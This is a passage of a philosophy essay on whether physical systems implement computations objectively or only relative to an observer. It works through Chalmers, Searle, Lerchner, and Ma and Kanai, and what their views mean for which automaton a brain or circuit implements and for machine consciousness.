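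Excluding derivative implementations doesn't rule out a separate mind in the prefrontal cortex, though. The whole brain implements the cortex's automaton derivatively, so we shouldn't count that automaton twice, but the cortex implements it in its own right. The 86 billion slightly smaller brains also remain, since each implements an automaton that leaves out a different neuron. Perhaps they all share one headache rather than having one each. Then we wouldn't have to count the headache billions of times when deciding how much it matters, but we would need an account of when two overlapping systems share an experience.

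We also can't say that derivative implementations never give rise to minds. A computer that simulates a brain implements the brain's automaton only because it implements a much more detailed automaton for its circuits, and Chalmers thinks such a computer could have experiences. So the rule can only be that we shouldn't count the *same* automaton again. That rule doesn't stop us from counting both of the two-valued automata that Shagrir's board implements. The board implements both by implementing a single three-valued automaton, but they are different from each other, or in different states.

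### Which level of detail matters?

The automata that a whole brain implements also differ in how much detail they include. One CSA might have a component for every neuron, while a coarser one might have a component for each cluster of a thousand neurons, with a state that depends only on how many of them are firing. If these counts reliably determined the counts at the next step, the brain would implement both CSAs. Suppose implementing either one is sufficient for a headache. The brain implements the coarser CSA by implementing the finer one, so it seems wrong to count two headaches.

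We still have to decide which CSA determines what the headache is like. The principle behind Chalmers' minimization argument favors the coarser one, if that CSA is enough to produce the system's behavior. But without some limit, the same principle would lead us back to something close to behaviorism.

If the automaton instead had a component for every molecule, replacing a neuron with a chip that did the same job would not preserve the automaton, and the argument that experience survives gradual replacement would fail.

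Chalmers' dancing qualia argument suggests a limit on how coarse the automaton can be. If people can notice any change in their experience while paying attention, different experiences should correspond to different states of the automaton. A CSA that recorded only the number of neurons firing in each cluster would be too coarse if a person could tell apart two headaches with the same counts. The replacement argument limits how fine the automaton can be, at least for anyone who accepts that chips would preserve experience. Many levels of detail probably lie between these limits.

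### Several experiences, or no fact about which one?

A brain with two experiences is different from a brain for which there is no fact about which experience it has. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's brain is in pain. The question has a definite answer if the brain has two minds and one of them is in pain, but not if nothing settles whether the brain is in pain.

Shagrir's gates support only the definite answer. On Chalmers' conditions, the board implements its automata on both readings, whichever one anyone prefers. If each automaton in its current state is sufficient for an experience, then both experiences occur. To get indeterminacy instead, we would have to add that the brain has exactly one mind and that nothing determines which one. Hemmo and Shenker say that empirically it seems we each have a single whole mind. But each of Shagrir's two minds would also seem to itself to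 be the only one, so we can't infer the number of minds from this impression.

Bostrom describes a case that comes closer to indeterminacy. Suppose a computer's AND gates give the right answer only 99 percent of the time, but by luck it runs an entire program without an error. Other computers follow in a series, each with slightly less reliable gates, until the last one's outputs are completely random but happen to be correct. The first computer runs the program and the last doesn't, but it is implausible that an entire experience disappears at some exact percentage in between. Bostrom suggests that a computer in the middle of the series might have a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85 of one, with an experience that feels no different from the full experience. He also considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the computer implements the program. Either way, the difficulty comes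 from unreliable parts, and a perfectly reliable board could still have two minds.

A brain implements different automata at different levels of detail. If every level that is sufficient for an experience produces one, and those experiences differ, the brain has several experiences. If only one level matters, something has to determine which. Chalmers could say that a law of nature does, in which case there is a fact about which experience occurs, even if we never discover the law. Someone who thinks that being in pain just is running a certain computation can't appeal to such a law. On their view, the nature of pain has to determine the right level, and if it doesn't, there may be no fact about whether some brains are in pain.

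## Does implementation need an observer?

Many of the problems so far arise because there are too many mappings between physical systems and automata. Searle's deeper worry is that physical systems compute only because people assign computations to them. If he is right, stricter conditions on mappings won't help, because even a brain that fit only one CSA would compute nothing until someone mapped it to that CSA.

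Searle reached this view ten years after the Chinese room argument. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains that the Chinese room was meant to show that a machine's symbols don't determine what they mean, while the later claim is that the machine's physics doesn't determine whether it has symbols at all. Preston points out that the later argument concedes less to computational theories. The Chinese room argument, if it works, shows that computation isn't sufficient for a mind, but the later one, if it works, also shows that computation can't be necessary and that the theory is incoherent rather than merely false.

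### Chalmers' reply to Searle

Searle argues that we define carburetors by their physical effects but computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s. That is why nobody suggests making a carburetor out of pigeons, while a psychologist has suggested in print that trained pigeons could implement a Turing machine by pecking. Searle concludes that something is a 0 only for whoever assigns it that role, because being a 0 isn't a physical feature like mass.

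Breaking a computation into simpler steps does not, by itself, seem to remove the need for an interpreter. A computer multiplies 6 by 8 by adding 6 to itself seven times, it adds by manipulating binary digits, and at the bottom there are only switches that flip between 0 and 1. Daniel Dennett thought that nothing at this level was complicated enough to need an interpreter. Searle answers that the switches have voltages, and that calling one voltage "0" takes an interpreter just as much as calling the whole process multiplication.

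Chalmers' definition of implementation, however, requires only that there *exist* a grouping and mapping of the system's states on which the causal transitions match the formal ones. Nothing physical has to be a 0 or a 1. Such a grouping can exist before anyone finds it, just as 91 was composite before anyone divided it by 7. The two-circuit board that runs the XOR automaton has a grouping on which it follows the rules, even if nobody has ever examined the board. Someone has to choose which automaton to ask about, but the answer then depends on the board. Chalmers therefore says that implementation is objective "whether or not computational properties are intrinsic to physics".

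Searle grants that we could no doubt find a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a run of the text editor vi. He only denies that the pattern is a computation unless some agent interprets it as one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "computation". Chalmers could drop the word and say that pain depends on having the causal pattern that a certain combinatorial-state automaton describes, with very little change to his theory.

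Searle also argues that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in. A word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody thinks that a typewriter works by implementing a word-processing program. This is true, but the strong conditionals in Chalmers' definition are already about what the material does. When a high voltage in the right circuit makes the left circuit go high, the voltage is the cause, and the CSA describes how such causes are organized. Searle can still doubt that this organization is enough for experience, but that is an objection to organizational invariance and doesn't show that implementation needs an observer.

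### The mapmaker

Lerchner's paper on the "abstraction fallacy", which Google DeepMind posted in March 2026, develops Searle's point into an argument that computation can't produce experience. We can set it out like this:

1. At the scale of brains and computers, physical processes are continuous.
2. Computation requires a finite alphabet of discrete symbols.
3. Only an agent that already has experiences can supply such an alphabet.
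4. So there is no computation without prior experience.
5. So computation can't be what produces experience.

The third premise depends on Lerchner's account of concepts, in which someone gets the concept of red by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common. A clustering program can sort pictures by color, but he thinks it gets only a location in a mathematical space, because no experience of red ties the examples together. On his account, the formal states of a computation are also concepts formed from experience, and they exist only in the mind of the *mapmaker*, his term for whoever assigns physical states to them. Functionalists think physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness, whereas Lerchner's order is physics, consciousness, concepts and then computation.

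The step from 4 to 5 doesn't follow. Suppose nothing computed until conscious engineers designed alphabets for it. The engineers' own experience then can't have come from their chips, but the chips might still have experiences. Parents have to exist before their children, but the children can still be conscious. So the first four claims would show at most that the earliest experiences didn't come from computation. That would still be a serious result, because a computational theory is supposed to explain our experiences too, and nobody designed an alphabet for the human brain.

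Lerchner has another argument that might fill this gap. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the symbol it stood for meant nothing. So the symbol's meaning has no effects, and Lerchner thinks an experience must be able to have some, or it couldn't make anyone say "I am in pain". But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner replies that experience is part of the organism's physical constitution and so has physical effects. A functionalist can say something similar about the chip, by identifying the pain with a pattern of physical causes in it rather than with the meaning of a symbol.

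### Settling and assigning

The third premise is the most important one for Chalmers, since his CSAs have finitely many states. Lerchner knows that physical systems can fall into discrete states without anyone's help, so he separates two things:

- *Discretization* is a system's physically settling into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts.
- *Alphabetization* is assigning those stable states to a finite set of symbols that someone has laid down in advance.

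He thinks physics provides the first and never the second. A simple memory circuit shows which of them a CSA needs. Any voltage above 2.5 climbs to 5, and any voltage below 2.5 falls to 0, so the circuit ends up at 5 whether it starts at 4.1 volts or 4.7. The circuit divides the voltages into two groups, and would divide them in the same place if there were no people. If two such circuits affect each other in the way the XOR automaton requires, we have two regions, two groups of states in each, and reliable transitions among the four combinations. Chalmers' definition requires nothing more, so the high voltage needn't stand for anything.

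Lerchner objects that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the computational description leaves out, and he infers that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules rather than the physics. But a description can ignore the difference between two states without inventing what they have in common. A room's temperature leaves out most of what its molecules are doing, yet it doesn't depend on anyone measuring it. It is also a physical fact about the memory circuit that the change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts doesn't affect where the voltage settles.

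This answers Lerchner only where the groups match the way the system settles. Chalmers' definition doesn't require that match and allows any grouping that gives the right transitions, including the one that made the growing rolls of paper count as an XOR automaton. Those groups exist whether or not anyone has thought of them, so they don't need an observer, but nothing in the physics distinguishes them.

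### Forward, backward and stock prices

Philosophers such as Piccinini hold that a mechanism's organization can determine what it computes without an interpreter. Lerchner replies with the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of stable voltages. He says the series could be a melody, the same melody backward, or a stream of stock prices, depending on the key we use to interpret it. It could also be noise if we divide the voltages more or less finely.

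Reading the voltages as stock prices instead of a melody changes only what they stand for, which isn't part of a CSA. Reading them as the melody backward isn't always possible with a fixed key from voltages to notes. Suppose the voltages go v1, v2, v1, v3, and we read them as the notes C, D, C, E. Backward, the melody is E, C, D, C, so v1 would have to stand for E at the first step and D at the third. A fixed key does work for a rising scale, where every note is different. Only the last reading necessarily changes how states are grouped, so only that reading raises a problem about which automaton the device implements. A single series of voltages is also very little evidence of which automaton that is, because implementation depends on what the device would have done from other states.

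Lerchner replies to several other objections. One is that neural networks don't use symbols because they work with continuous quantities. He answers that each quantity is a floating-point number from a finite list, and that even on an analog chip, identifying a pattern of charge as a "hidden state" already makes it a symbol. Another objection is that the computer could be given a body. He agrees that cameras and motors can settle what a robot's symbols refer to, but points out that the converter behind the camera turns voltages into integers on a scale that somebody calibrated. He also denies that experience could emerge from computation as wetness emerges from water molecules, because wetness comes from what the molecules physically do, whereas he considers a computation only a description.

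The reply about calibration conflates how a device got its structure with what maintains it. A thermostat that someone has set to 18 degrees will keep switching the heating at 18 degrees after everyone has moved out. The reply about hidden states rests on the assumption that picking out a state means assigning it a symbol, which is the point in dispute.

Lerchner also denies that his theory puts a little reader inside the head. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters its continuous surroundings into discrete states without the organism choosing the divisions. This seems to weaken his third premise, because if metabolism can do this, perhaps a circuit can too. He could reply that only a living, experiencing thing gives the divisions a meaning, but a CSA needs only the divisions.

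### AND or OR?

*From Maps to Metabolism* supports Lerchner with the logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage we call "true", an example it takes from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. Here is the gate under both readings:

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V is true | If 0 V is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
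| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR, but both describe the same gate, which outputs one of the two values only when both inputs have that value. We label that value "true" in the third column and "false" in the fourth. Choosing the labels separately for each of the three wires can give eight different functions, including NAND and NOR, but never exclusive-or. This is because one row of the gate's table always has a different output from the other three, while exclusive-or has two rows with each output.

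The same thing happens with a whole automaton. Suppose we count low voltages as 1 on the XOR board:

| State of the board | Next state | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, high | high, high | 01 → 11 | 10 → 00 |
| high, high | high, low | 11 → 10 | 00 → 01 |
| high, low | low, high | 10 → 01 | 01 → 10 |
| low, low | low, low | 00 → 00 | 11 → 11 |

The last column describes the same automaton with different names. The first component still copies the second, three of the states still form a cycle, and the fourth still leads to itself. The second component now becomes 1 when the two old values are the *same*, so someone could say that the board no longer computes exclusive-or, but this difference comes only from the names. If pain depends on the automaton's structure, it can't depend on which names we use.

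This reply works as long as the labels divide the physical states in the same place and experience does not depend on what the values mean. The first condition holds here but fails for Shagrir's three-level gate, whose two readings group medium voltages differently. An example in *From Maps to Metabolism* bears on the second. The paper describes a chess program reused to control colored lights in an art installation, and argues that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. Even if there is no fact about whether it is playing chess, there is still a fact about how its states affect one another, which is all that Chalmers needs.

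Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that more complex logical systems are consistent with fewer functions, but they maintain that what a system computes still depends partly on the threshold we choose. They make a similar point against Miłkowski, who appeals to natural selection to avoid needing an interpreter. They say that selection favors mechanisms that do something useful, but doesn't determine a unique computational description of them. This is a good objection to the claim that a brain performs exactly one computation. Chalmers doesn't make that claim, and each description can be true of the brain without an observer.

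They also argue more generally that if neurons and silicon can run the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type to which both belong, and that it takes a mapmaker to identify which systems belong to the type. But lumps of iron ore and coils of wire can both be magnets. Although it takes a person to classify them together, they attract nails whether or not anyone does.

### Intrinsic computational functionalism

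Ma and Kanai try to state what a computational property must be like if it is to avoid this whole family of objections. They call their view intrinsic computational functionalism, and it has two criteria:

- *System-intrinsic instantiation.* We can specify the property without an observer's labels, and it stays the same if we rename the system's variables while leaving its dynamics alone. Similarly, a triangle keeps its angles if we swap the names of the x- and y-axes.
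- *Causal-dynamical organization under intervention.* The system has variables that constrain one another, and the organization shows in what happens when someone changes one of them.

"Computes AND" fails the first criterion if taken literally, but the arrangement common to both readings passes. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, passes the first criterion and responds reliably to intervention. But in a simple description it has only one variable, so it lacks the organization the second criterion requires. A lookup table lacks it too. A recording fails because changing one of its intermediate states doesn't have the effects it would have had in the original. Ma and Kanai's positive example is a Hopfield network, a set of interconnected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. A small disturbance dies away, and a larger one sends the network to a different pattern,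 whatever we call the units. They don't think such a network is conscious, because they offer the criteria as necessary, not sufficient.

Ma and Kanai then sort the choices that go into describing a system into three tiers:

| Tier | What we choose | An example | Can the choice be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Labels | Calling 5 V "true" | No, it only changes the names |
| (ii) | The system's boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions | Recording firing rates or membrane voltages | Yes, if interventions don't have the predicted effects |
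| (iii) | The level of detail, by a measure applied to the system's own dynamics | Treating all high voltages as one state | Yes, once we have made the choices at tier (ii) and picked a measure |

Ma and Kanai grant that Searle, Putnam and Lerchner refute any theory that puts experience at tier (i). Lerchner would say that choosing a set of permitted interventions is just choosing another alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that a bad choice of variables or interventions can lead to false predictions, while a label can't. This reply seems right, and it explains why it is a mistake to assume that identifying a state always means just naming it.

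### Is this the condition that Chalmers wanted?

Chalmers left open how to exclude the growing memory, and suggested that each formal transition might need a uniform causal mechanism. The second criterion alone doesn't exclude the memory, because the memory's rolls do affect one another. It also doesn't exclude the XOR board that runs on recordings and keeps its old wiring as backup, because that board responds correctly to every intervention. The third tier is more promising.

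One measure Ma and Kanai mention is *effective information*, which they take from Erik Hoel. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and work out how many bits of information the next state carries about the state we set.

Suppose we describe each circuit on the XOR board by ten voltage levels, five low and five high. There are 100 joint states, and they lead in equal numbers to four outcomes, which gives 2 bits. If we group the levels into high and low, each of the four joint states leads to a different one, which still gives 2 bits.

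When each of the growing memory's two rolls holds two symbols, each roll can read 00, 01, 10 or 11. That makes 16 joint states, each leading to a different result, which gives 4 bits of effective information. If we group the strings by the labels that make the memory look like the XOR automaton, we get only 2 bits. If we choose the description with the most effective information, and prefer the coarser one in a tie, the board implements the XOR automaton and the memory doesn't. This comes close to what Chalmers was looking for. Nobody has to judge which groupings are natural, and the memory's XOR grouping scores lower for the right reason, which is that strings with the same label have no shared effect.

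But this result depends on what we left out of the description. When voltages of 4.1 and 4.7 both settle at 5, the difference between them goes into slightly different amounts of heat in the wires. If we include the heat among the variables, different starting states of the board again lead to different results, and the most detailed description ranks highest, as it did for the memory. Leaving out the heat is a choice at tier (ii). Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the third tier is objective only once we have made such choices well, and that they have no principle within the system itself for making them. They also leave open which measure to use, saying that this depends partly on what one takes consciousness to be.

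Ma and Kanai rely on experiments to constrain the choices at tier (ii). Experiments can rule out a description that makes false predictions, but they can't distinguish between two whose predictions are all true. Both readings of Shagrir's gate correctly predict what will happen after any intervention they describe. An engineer can use either, but a theory of pain must specify whether one or both of them matter, and Ma and Kanai's criteria don't determine which. An observer's preference wouldn't fill this gap in the theory.

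### Could computation depend on an observer harmlessly?

In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer agrees with Searle that implementation is "a purely observer-dependent act of ascription". This doesn't worry him, because he keeps the simple mapping account and gives up computational sufficiency.

Without the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind, Schweizer can still use computation as the mathematics of a science of the mind, much as physicists use four-dimensional geometry in special relativity. He notes that electrical engineers don't regard simple mappings as a threat to their work. On his view, a real counterexample to the computational theory would be something that showed the right abilities even though no computation could explain them.

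He thinks Searle and the defenders of sufficiency both wrongly assume that being a mind is an intrinsic property of certain lumps of matter. If being a mind is instead a matter of degree and useful classification, as he thinks being a brain is, then something that depends on an observer can explain minds without conflict.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't settle the matter for pain. Someone who agrees with Schweizer about the word "computation" but still thinks pain comes from how neurons affect one another needs a theory of which causal patterns matter. That theory would raise the same questions about grouping and detail as Chalmers' does.
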